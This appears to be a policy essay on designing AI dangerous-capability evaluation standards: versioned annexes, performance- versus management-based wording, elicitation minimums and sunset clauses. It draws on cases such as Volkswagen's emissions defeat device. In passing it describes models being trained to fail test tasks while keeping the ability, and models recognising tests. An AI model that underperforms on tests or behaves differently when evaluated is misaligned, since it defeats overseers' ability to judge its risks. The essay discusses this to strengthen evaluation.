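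An outsider cannot use those data to check whether a secret task resembles a real attack or whether the evaluators scored it correctly. The standards body could help by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each task annex on the day it takes effect. When it retires the annex, it could release the harmless tasks, and anyone could confirm from the fingerprint that nobody had altered them. An independent reviewer would have to inspect the rest.

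Secrecy also conflicts with linking, because tasks that appear in both editions to connect them stay in use longer and are more likely to leak. If a model has seen the shared tasks in training, the new tasks look harder than they are by comparison, and the committee will set the new threshold too low. This mistake errs on the side of caution, but it would burden developers whose models are less capable than the test suggests.

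### NIST's year-numbered reports

NIST already publishes one AI report in editions numbered by year. The report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies attacks on AI systems and gives them standard names. NIST released the draft of the 2023 edition in March 2023 (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023) but did not publish the final text until January 2024 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024). For the 2025 edition, NIST restructured the part on generative AI and added an index of attacks.

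When NIST released that edition in March 2025, it planned to update the report every year, according to NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The draft of the next edition came out more than 19 months later, in November 2026. It concentrates on attacks against AI agents and adds an index of them. NIST is still taking comments on the draft, so the final version of the edition numbered 2026 may well come out in 2027.

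NIST has also changed the document's base number, from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. Readers of a contract that specifies "the current edition of NIST AI 100-2" may therefore end up with the 2025 text. A standards body that wants people to use undated references should change only the edition number when it revises a document.

These reports are easier to version than capability tests because they contain definitions and classifications. NIST has to explain what changed between editions, but it never has to convert a score.

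### Retiring old editions

Separate annexes would let evaluators get new tasks without waiting for a new core. But old editions could stay in use for years, as old versions of TLS did.

A developer usually wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test, so it has little reason to keep using old tasks, on which a capable model scores high. But it may prefer an old elicitation annex, which gives the model less time or poorer tools, or an old threshold combined with new, harder tasks. The core should therefore state which editions may be used together, instead of letting developers choose.

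Each new annex should also name the edition it replaces and the date after which results from the old edition no longer support a decision to release a model. Evaluators could run both editions for perhaps three months before that date to get the scores needed to link them. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose machine-readable, versioned labels for AI systems, covering bias, energy use and training data. If test results carried similar labels, a regulator's software could automatically reject any that cited a retired edition.

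The standards body cannot rewrite contracts and laws that have copied an old annex. It can, however, state in the core that a result from a retired edition does not show compliance with the standard. A customer could still ask for the old test, but the developer could no longer use the result to claim compliance with the current standard.

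## Performance-based wording: requiring a result instead of a named test

Dated annexes let a committee replace an old test quickly, but someone still has to write each new test. A standard could instead name no test and require developers to show, by whatever method works best at the time, that a model will not help people cause severe harm. Rules of this kind are very old. The Code of Hammurabi required a builder to make a house's walls solid, without prescribing how (Coglianese and Nash, *Performance-Based Regulation*, 2003). Such a rule can outlast many changes in building methods, but it works only if an inspector can tell whether the walls are solid, even when the builder tries to disguise weak ones.

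### Rules about methods, results and plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares prescriptive and performance-based rules with management-based rules, which require a firm to plan how it will reach a public goal, and usually to follow the plan and keep records. For example, a government that wants safe chicken could write a prescriptive rule that sets a cooking temperature, a performance-based rule that limits the Salmonella in samples of the finished product, or a management-based rule that requires each plant to work out where contamination might occur and how to prevent it.

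Prescriptive rules work best when firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, because one method then suits them all. Performance-based rules need a result that the regulator can measure cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules where neither condition holds, since a firm usually knows more than an inspector about how its own process could go wrong.

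Dangerous AI capabilities seem to meet neither condition. Developers' methods change every few months, and nobody can directly measure how many attacks a model would make possible. Coglianese and Nash describe the same difficulty with nuclear accidents. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions with a monitor in the chimney, but has to use modelling to predict a rare disaster. One participant in the workshop they summarise worried that this would lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms present their own data in too favourable a light.

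Performance-based rules also vary in how specific they are. One rule might require a railway to stop plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, while another might require it to keep plants at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but dry grass four feet away can still catch fire. The first rule covers that grass, although the railway and the inspector may disagree about whether it is a hazard.

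Several workshop participants thought performance-based rules were preferable in most situations. The organisers searched the literature for a systematic study comparing such rules with other kinds and found none, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases.

### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand adopted performance-based building rules in 1991, after a review found the old system inefficient and costly. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, describes what followed.

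The Building Act set broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and created a Building Industry Authority to work out how builders could show they had met these objectives. Local councils approved buildings, but a developer could use a private certifier instead, and the council had to accept the certificate. The Act specified no inspections during construction. It left owners responsible for choosing a certifier and gave them no specific legal protection against defects.

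Builders found cheaper methods, as the reformers had hoped. But from the mid-1990s water leaked into new buildings, especially apartment blocks and expensive houses covered in panels or artificial stucco. Early reports put the number of affected homes at up to 18,000, though nobody knew the true figure. Several large building firms around Auckland went into receivership because of the expected repair costs, and owners sued their councils. Insurers stopped covering certifiers, and many certifiers had to close because they could not legally work without insurance.

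The Hunn Report found that the rules had no performance objective for providing shelter and too little detail on keeping out moisture. There were no approved methods for making a building weathertight, and the system for certifying products such as wall panels was inadequate. Councils and certifiers therefore had to judge unfamiliar walls with little guidance, and many certifiers were poorly trained. Developers could also build where the council was lenient or take their plans to a private certifier, and May calls the result a race to the bottom.

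May does not blame performance-based wording itself. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive rules, and Vancouver stopped builders from using such walls until Canada had updated its code. May thinks New Zealand would probably have had leaks under its old rules too, but that officials would have dealt with them before they became a crisis. Nobody can test that claim, but both official inquiries also supported keeping the performance-based approach. New Zealand had given builders more freedom without paying for enough skilled people to check the results. If AI developers could choose their own evaluators, they would have the same opportunity to seek a lenient one.

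### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars sold in the United States had to meet a precise limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the government had a laboratory test for it. Some of the engines could not meet the limit without reducing the cars' performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*.

One way to control these gases is to collect them in a trap in the exhaust system. AEI, an American think tank, explains that when the trap is full, the car injects diesel fuel into it to break the gases down. That fuel does not drive the car, so the car uses more fuel and loses some performance.

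Volkswagen installed software that recognised the emissions test from signs such as the wheels turning while nobody moved the steering wheel. The software let the emissions controls work properly during the test and cut them back on the road. Volkswagen evaded the limit for seven years (The Regulatory Review, *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, 2017). Outside researchers began to uncover the deception when they drove the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The deception led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

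American regulators had seen a similar case in the 1990s. Makers of truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* reports that the engines passed, but their computers allegedly changed the fuel mixture after some time on the road to make the trucks more responsive. The government sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million.

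These rules were performance-based in that manufacturers could use any engine technology, but they prescribed the conditions under which the government would measure the result. A requirement that a model "score below 60% on test X" has the same structure and weakness. A developer could train its model to fail tasks like those in test X without removing the underlying ability. The model might also recognise the test without anyone intending it to, as some models already do.

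AEI's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* points out that a difference between laboratory and road results does not prove cheating. But an evaluator can investigate the difference without first proving intent. The software Volkswagen used to cheat would have been much harder to write if the government had varied the test conditions unpredictably and regularly measured cars on the road.

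A firm can also follow a performance-based rule honestly and still cause harm. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open, and manufacturers complied. Many adults also struggled with the containers and left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators eventually required containers that adults could open easily. Similarly, a developer might lower its model's score on a biology test by making the model refuse most biology questions, and researchers might then switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

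### Rules that require a plan

Since the late 1990s, American meat and fish plants have had to follow a management-based system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant identifies the steps where food could become contaminated and sets a limit for each, such as a maximum temperature. It then monitors those steps, corrects any problem and records what it did.

Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella in samples of meat and poultry fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, and that illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

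Compliance was poor, however. When the government reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44 and an incomplete hazard analysis in 42 of them. Many inspectors had spent their careers inspecting carcasses by sight and smell and lacked the training to judge a plan for controlling bacteria. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review all the plans. Plants also had little reason to list a hazard that was expensive to fix and unlikely to be noticed by an inspector. An AI developer whose staff thought of a new way to misuse a model would have the same incentive not to list it.

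*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recommends management-based rules for AI. Coglianese and Crum argue that general-purpose models have too many uses, and change too quickly, for uniform performance tests to work well. Such tests can suit a system with a narrow job, such as braking a car. They leave open how demanding the plans required under management-based rules should be.

The objection to uniform tests is weaker for dangerous capabilities than for AI in general. A committee can test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen without foreseeing everything people might do with the model. The speed of change is still a problem, even for a test that narrow.

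### One clause in three forms

The clause "score below 60% on test X" could appear in a standard in any of these forms:

| Form | Clause | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The developer must run test X, edition 2027-1, with ten attempts at each task and the listed tools. The model must score below 60%. | The edition, settings, logs and score |
| Performance-based | The developer must rule out that the model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. | Whether the evidence supports the claim, which takes expert judgement |
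| Management-based | The developer must write down how the model could help a novice, how it will test for this, and which results will make it add safeguards or delay release. It must follow this plan. | Whether the plan covers the known threats, and whether the developer followed it |

Suppose the developer uses the listed settings and the model scores 55 percent on test X. An outside team with better tools then gets 75 percent from the same model. Under the prescriptive clause, the model still passes. Under the performance-based clause, the outside result is strong evidence against the developer's claim, though the assessor has to decide whether 75 percent amounts to meaningful help. Under the management-based clause, the outcome depends on what the developer's plan requires when outsiders get a higher score. If the plan does not cover this, the assessor can criticise the plan but may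 have no ground for stopping the release.

### What it takes to rule out help to a novice

An assessor cannot apply the performance-based clause until somebody defines "meaningful help". Suppose the committee defines it as an increase of more than 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills.

A developer could test this with an uplift study in which 50 novices use the model and 50 work without it. If five people in each group succeed, the observed difference is zero, with a standard error of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50), or 6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −12 to +12 points, so the study cannot rule out a 10-point increase. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −6 to +6 points, which would rule out an increase of that size.

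A larger study does not help if its participants use the model less effectively than a real attacker would. They might have an ordinary chat window and two days, while the attacker has months, software that lets the model search the scientific literature, and a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing. The model might raise the success rate from 10 to 12 percent under the study's conditions but from 10 to 25 percent under the attacker's, so a negative result covers only the methods the evaluators tried.

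The clause therefore needs a minimum level of elicitation. The standard could require evaluators to match the time, money and tools of the attacker in the threat model, and to test a version of the model that does not refuse. On tasks that the model can attempt alone, evaluators could also keep doubling the model's budget until its score levels off. If the scores were 20, 31, 39, 44 and 45 percent, the last doubling would have added only one point, which would give the evaluators some reason to stop. A team that stopped at 31 percent would have missed a large part of the model's ability. Even a level score does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because elicitation methods improve.

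The developer would report the score at each budget, along with the tools, the number of attempts, the evaluators' experience and the methods that failed. A second team, which the developer did not choose, would get the same version of the model and its own budget for a sample of the tasks. If this team scored clearly higher, the developer would have to repeat its work before its result counted. This would give developers a reason to try hard the first time, even though they usually want a low score.

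With these additions, the developer claims only that evaluators who made at least a stated amount of effort found no increase above 10 points, not that it has ruled out all meaningful help. An assessor can check this narrower claim, although it is less comforting to the public.

### The dispute over "state of the art"

A minimum level of elicitation will also go out of date. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, a committee must either write specific requirements and revise them as fast as the technology changes, or use abstract terms such as "state-of-the-art" and "best practices", which give users and auditors little guidance.

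The report illustrates the choice with hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, requires particular safeguards, such as citations that users can see, and makes certification depend on outside tests. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention hallucinations and leaves organisations to decide how to verify a system. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, while ISO/IEC 42001 will probably change about every five years. Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They disclose this and acknowledge that their standard is more burdensome and "something of a moving target".

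Choi makes the sharpest criticism of abstract wording in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework refers readers to a control under which they fix security flaws within "organization-defined response times", so one company could choose a week and another a year. The framework sets no minimum requirements, so any organisation can claim to follow it, and outsiders cannot use the claim to compare two companies. Yet a 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's.

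Supporters of flexible wording can reply that it attracts companies that would reject a strict standard, and that later editions can require more once enough companies take part. The Cybersecurity Framework became popular largely because it was flexible. Choi answers that participation is "an empty prize" unless some organisations can fail to qualify, and that NIST has not used its revisions to add objective measures.

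Choi does not think that NIST could solve the problem simply by writing stricter rules, because experts still disagree about what makes software good and there is no consensus for a central agency to find. Encryption is an exception, and NIST's standards for it are specific. Much of capability testing is probably closer to software quality than to encryption, which is a reason for its standards to be specific only where evaluators agree.

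The reply to Choi is reasonable for voluntary guidance in a young field. It is much weaker once a law legally protects companies that follow the text, because a company should not get a legal defence from a document it would satisfy whatever it did.

The words "state of the art" can still be useful in a law if a named body regularly publishes what they currently mean. The payment-card council did something similar when it tied its minimum version of TLS to NIST's advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead combines general HACCP requirements with detailed, non-binding guidance, as Coglianese and Lazer explain. A fish plant may depart from the guidance if it can show scientifically that its own method is equally safe. W3C likewise keeps its techniques for web accessibility separate from the success criteria. The main danger is that inspectors start treating the guidance as compulsory,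 as auditors did with password rules.

### Where each form fits

Prescriptive wording suits record-keeping, reporting and the minimum level of elicitation. Evaluators can agree on these more easily than on what counts as dangerous, and results are hard to compare if every developer handles them differently. The details belong in the dated annexes.

The core of the standard can state the developer's basic duty as a result to achieve, and the threshold annex can define "meaningful help" numerically. Performance-based wording also works well for safeguards, because evaluators can attack them directly. Trout and colleagues compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. Evaluators of a model would count how many standard attacks get past its safeguards.

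Management-based wording is the best choice for threats that nobody yet knows how to test for. The standard should require developers to follow their plans as well as write them. Massachusetts makes factories plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them carry out the plan. Coglianese and Lazer think this can be enough when the plan also serves the firm's own interests. But a developer could lose months of sales if its plan requires it to delay a release, so following the plan may well be against its interests.

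Regulators could also review AI developers' plans more thoroughly than American inspectors reviewed food plants' plans, because far fewer companies build the most capable models than run food plants. Canada approves fish plants' plans in advance, while the FDA, which has fewer resources, checks them afterwards. Approval in advance is worth the extra cost for an AI model, because discovering a bad plan after release may be too late. Plans also need to be backed by measured results, just as the US Department of Agriculture tests meat for Salmonella whatever a plant's plan contains.

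A prescriptive test requirement can include an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if the firm shows that it works as well. Coglianese and Nash describe such clauses as a way to soften prescriptive rules. With this clause, a developer that has a better biology test could use it without waiting for the next annex. The developer should have to get the assessor's agreement before running the new test, because otherwise it could try several tests and report the one on which its model scored lowest.

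## Sunset clauses: when a test or a result should stop counting

The evidence that developers submit under a standard will go out of date, however the standard words its requirements. A standard can set an end date for its own text, for a test listed in an annex, or for one model's result on that test.

A standard's duties usually outlast its test tasks, and a result can go out of date even sooner. If a model scores 34 percent on the current cyber tasks in March 2027, by December that score may understate what the model can do because someone has found a better way to prompt it.

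### What happens if nobody acts

A review clause and a sunset clause can both require a committee to do the same work by the same date, but if the committee does nothing, the rule continues under a review clause and lapses under a sunset clause. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that this difference matters a great deal because passing a law takes so much effort. Opponents of a permanent law have to win a vote to repeal it, while opponents of a temporary one only have to block its renewal.

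In return, legislators can decide again when they know more. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a new company in stages and can stop at each one. Deciding in stages is most useful when the first decision has a good chance of being wrong, as it often does with newly recognised risks. Renewal also gives companies a reason to be honest, since legislators can punish a company that misled them last time. This could help with AI, because developers know far more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

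But if the first decision was right, having to renew it takes effort and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good rule. Kysar (2011) finds that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

### Renewal in practice

American states began passing sunset laws for their agencies in 1976. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, cite a survey that found twelve states had given up sunset reviews, partly because of their cost, heavy lobbying and disappointment that they had not ended more agencies. Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005), who studied nine countries and the European Union in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*, offer an explanation. An expiry date, which is meant to make supporters justify a rule again, in practice alerts the officials, companies and interest groups that wanted the rule. They have the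 expertise to defend it, and people who want to end it seldom have allies as strong.

Most Australian federal regulations expire automatically about ten years after registration. *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset* gives figures from an official review in 2017. Of 2,024 instruments listed for expiry, 413 lapsed, and agencies repealed 340 and replaced 462. More than a third therefore disappeared without a replacement, which suggests that the system clears away old rules.

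Sunsetting worked less well for important instruments. In 2016 the government exempted the Migration Regulations, saying that they were costly to rewrite and that it already amended them regularly. Argument, a former adviser to the Senate committee that questioned the exemption, replies that regulations already kept up to date should not be so costly to remake. In March 2017 a minister reissued a maritime safety code of more than 200 pages nine days before it would have lapsed, with its content unchanged because a review was unfinished. The government had warning of such deadlines, since it has to give Parliament a list of expiring instruments up to 18 months ahead, according to the Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*.

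The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a statistical study of sunset laws in American states from 1963 to 2022. Ryan Quandt, a co-author who works for the institute, concludes that these laws do the most good when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit". That fits the Australian examples, but the evidence is thin. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, noted a "dearth of empirical studies" of how temporary laws work in practice.

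Standards bodies have had similar trouble. On paper, the IETF had a stricter rule than ISO's five-yearly review. Its leadership had to review any standard that stayed at an early stage for 24 months, and again every year afterwards. In a message quoted by a contributor who signed as paf (2003), Harald Alvestrand, then the IETF's chair, wrote that this rule had been "sleeping" throughout his time there. Whenever the subject came up, people objected to spending effort on it. The oldest standard still at the first stage dated from 1975.

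The IETF's working drafts expire automatically if nobody updates them for six months. A proposal on the IETF's website calls this expiry "illusory", because the drafts stay in a public archive and some authors upload a new copy every six months with no significant change. *Removing Expiration Notices from Internet-Drafts* (Thomson and Hoffman, 2024) proposed abolishing the expiry dates, but it expired in July 2024. On a mailing list, Brian (2019) had defended the dates as a reminder that a draft is only a draft, and as a sign that a proposal may have lost momentum.

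An expired draft is still useful to read, so the IETF's expiry rule does little harm. But an AI developer could likewise keep citing an expired test result unless somebody refused to accept it. Website certificates avoid this problem because browsers enforce the expiry date.

### How long standards and tests last

To choose an end date, a committee needs some idea of how long a test will stay useful. In *Factors Influencing the Lifetime of Telecommunication and Information Technology Standards*, Blind (2010) used a database published by the British, German and French standards bodies to study how long such standards stay in force.

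Averaging the lifetimes of withdrawn standards underestimates how long standards last, because it leaves out those that have lasted longest. Suppose a standards body published ten standards ten years ago and withdrew four of them, after two, four, five and five years. Those four lasted four years on average. The other six have already lasted ten years each, so the average for all ten is at least 7.6 years. Blind therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical research that estimates lifetimes even when some patients are still alive.

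Official lifetimes run from publication to withdrawal, but a standard can stop being useful long before it is withdrawn. DES was in force for 28 years, but after 16 years Wiener published a design for a machine to break it. A committee that used official lifetimes to set an end date would probably set it much too late.

Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, cites a study of how long 100 such reviews stayed current. The median was 5.5 years, but 23 percent were out of date within two years and 7 percent when they appeared. A single review date would therefore be too late for some topics and too early for others. NHMRC (2024), Australia's medical research council, advises giving each recommendation in a guideline its own review date. Setting separate review dates for cyber and biological tasks in AI evaluations would apply the same principle.

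AI tests last for much less time. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months and Cybench in 18.

### The timing condition

If a committee chooses tasks that will stay useful for 14 more months and then takes 24 months to publish the standard, the tasks will already have been useless for ten months when the standard is published.

More generally, let *L* be the useful life left in the tasks when the committee chooses them. Let *R* be the revision time, from that choice to publication, and *T* the transition time before developers must use the new edition. Developers then get *L* − *R* − *T* months of useful testing, so the tasks are worth listing only if

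*R* + *T* < *L*.

| Procedure | *R* | *T* | Useful months left if *L* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full standard on a 24-month track | 24 | 0 | −10 |
| Finished draft that still needs ISO's final year of voting and processing | 12 | 3 | −1 |
| Annex from a standing group | 4 | 3 | 7 |

In the middle row, ISO's voting and processing would use up nearly all the useful time even if the experts finished drafting on the day they chose the tasks. A committee that waited six months to see how well a new test worked would start with only eight useful months left, and even the standing group's annex would then give developers just one month of useful testing.

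Unbroken coverage also requires each annex to stay useful until the next one takes effect. If a new annex takes effect every *P* months, then *R* + *T* + *P* ≤ *L*. With the standing group's figures, a new annex every six months would just fit, since 4 + 3 + 6 = 13, but the group would have to start work on each annex before the previous one took effect, because preparation takes seven months. An annual annex would need tasks that stayed useful for at least 19 months.

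How long a result counts should likewise depend on how long the test takes. If an automated cyber test takes two weeks and its result counts for six months, the developer can easily repeat it. An uplift study with 400 novices might take four months, so a six-month limit would keep the developer running studies most of the time. Results from slow tests therefore need to count for longer, but should expire early if something important changes.

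### Dates and events

An expiry date is easy to check, but the committee has to guess it in advance. Tying expiry to an event can end a test or a result at the right moment, if people can agree that the event has happened. With WCAG 1.0, people could not agree on whether the expiry conditions had been met.

Different events should end different things. The figures in this table are only examples.

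| Event | Possible definition | What should expire |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores near the ceiling | Any model passes 85 percent | That edition of the test tasks |
| New model | The developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | Results for the earlier version, as evidence about the new one |
| Better elicitation | An outside team scores at least 10 points higher with the same model and tasks | Results obtained with the weaker method, and the elicitation annex |
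| Incident | Investigators find that someone used the model for a step that tests had rated beyond it | The relevant results for that model, at once |

Saturation is easy to measure, but the developer of the best model may not publish its scores. The core of the standard could require developers to report scores confidentially to the standards body. Work on a successor should start before saturation, for example when the best model scores 60 percent, to leave time for linking the two editions.

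"A new model generation" would make a poor trigger for retesting, because companies name their own versions and could call a major change a minor update. Retraining and new tools are easier to define. But small changes happen constantly, so the standard would need to specify which changes require a full test and which need only a short check.

The elicitation trigger depends on outsiders having access to the model. It also matters most for safety, because an old elicitation method produces low scores that may wrongly excuse a developer from taking precautions. An incident is the clearest sign that a test has failed, but it comes too late to be the main safeguard.

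Event triggers make planning harder, since a developer could finish testing in May and find in June that the results no longer count. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordas, 2015) suggests that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society and provide certainty in the long run. A reasonable compromise would be to accept existing results for 60 days after a test saturates, but to allow no grace period after an incident or a much higher score from an outside team.

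The safest arrangement is to give a test a fixed expiry date and let events bring it forward. If the test still works well on that date, the committee could extend it once. Underhill and Ayres describe two ways to write a condition for extending a rule. A favourable evaluation can keep the rule in force automatically, or it can allow legislators to renew it. Automatic extension is better for a test, because opponents could otherwise block the renewal of one that still works. A test could qualify for extension if the best model still fails at least 40 percent of the tasks and the test still separates models known to differ in ability.

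### When no successor is ready

The main objection to automatic expiry is that a test may lapse before anyone has agreed on a new one. Suppose an annex lapses on 31 December 2027 and its replacement takes effect in July 2028. In March 2028 a developer wants to release a model that scores 40 percent on the old tasks, where the threshold for stronger safeguards was 60 percent.

| Default | What the developer must do in March | Who gains if the successor is late |
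|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | Developers |
| The old test stays as a minimum | Run the old test, but a low score no longer shows full compliance | Mostly developers whose models score low on it |
| A stricter rule applies | Use the stronger safeguards whatever the score | People who want tighter rules, and rivals that already use such safeguards |
| The old test stays in full force until a successor is ready | Run the old test and release with ordinary safeguards | Developers that do well under the old test, and companies that sell it |

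The first default would be dangerous because developers' experts often help write the tests. A company could raise technical objections to a new annex until the old one lapsed, without having to oppose the new one openly. Gersen's point that blocking is easier than repealing applies especially here, since the companies are few and well informed, while the people they might put at risk are numerous and mostly unaware of the committee.

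Keeping the old test as a minimum avoids a period with no test in force. This works fairly well for tasks, because a high score on easy tasks is still a reason to investigate, but badly for elicitation, where the old method may miss much of the model's ability. A sunset clause that lets nothing lapse until a successor is ready would work much like a review clause. NIST kept renewing DES partly because it had no successor to offer.

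A stricter default gives developers a reason to help finish the successor. Underhill and Ayres mention a proposal by the legal scholar Yair Listokin that a deliberately unwelcome law could replace an expiring one, so that legislators feel pressure to act. The pressure works only if companies believe the strict rule will apply. The government would probably drop a ban on all releases within a week, because it would face the same complaints that led the payment-card council to postpone its TLS deadline. A rule requiring stronger safeguards is more believable, since Anthropic has already released Claude Opus 4 with them as a precaution.

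This default can be abused too. Members who want strict rules could delay the successor, and a large company might tolerate expensive safeguards that a smaller rival could not afford. The body that issues the annexes would also gain bargaining power over developers. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes legislatures gaining similar power over agencies. To limit these problems, the core could give the final decision to a standing group whose members do not work for developers, require the group to publish its reasons, and let an outside expert panel approve lighter safeguards for a particular model.

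Some postponements will still be necessary. Australian law allows only one for each instrument. After a 12-month postponement for its legal-services directions, the Attorney-General's Department could not get another, so it reissued the directions before the government had finished considering the reforms. A limit on postponements can force a decision without ensuring that the new text is any good. An AI standard could allow one postponement of three months and apply the stricter default after that.

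### Which of the three should lapse

The core of the standard should have a review clause but no automatic expiry. Its duties to test models, report results and respond to uncertainty should go out of date slowly, and if they lapsed, every annex would lose its force at once. Gersen's case for temporary laws on new risks is a reason to include an automatic expiry, because fears about AI might turn out to be exaggerated. But if models posed little danger, good tests would show it, and developers would escape most of the costly safeguards without changing the core. A review every five years, with a published decision and reasons, would be enough to deal with duties that proved mistaken.

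Test annexes should lapse automatically, after a year at most for fast-moving subjects such as cyber. If no successor is ready, the stricter default should apply, and the old tasks can stay in use as a supplementary check. Annexes that depend on each other, such as a set of tasks and its thresholds, should expire together. Australian law allows something similar, since the government can change expiry dates as part of a "thematic review" (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Sunsetting of legislative instruments*, 2025).

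Automatic expiry is easiest to apply to results, because a developer can renew one by running the current test again, without a committee vote. If the developer doesn't retest, nobody else's rules change. When people use a model through the developer's own servers, an expired result could require the developer to add safeguards or restrict access until it retests. This is no longer possible once the developer has published the model's weights, so before allowing such a release, an assessor should ask how much higher the score might go with several years of better elicitation.
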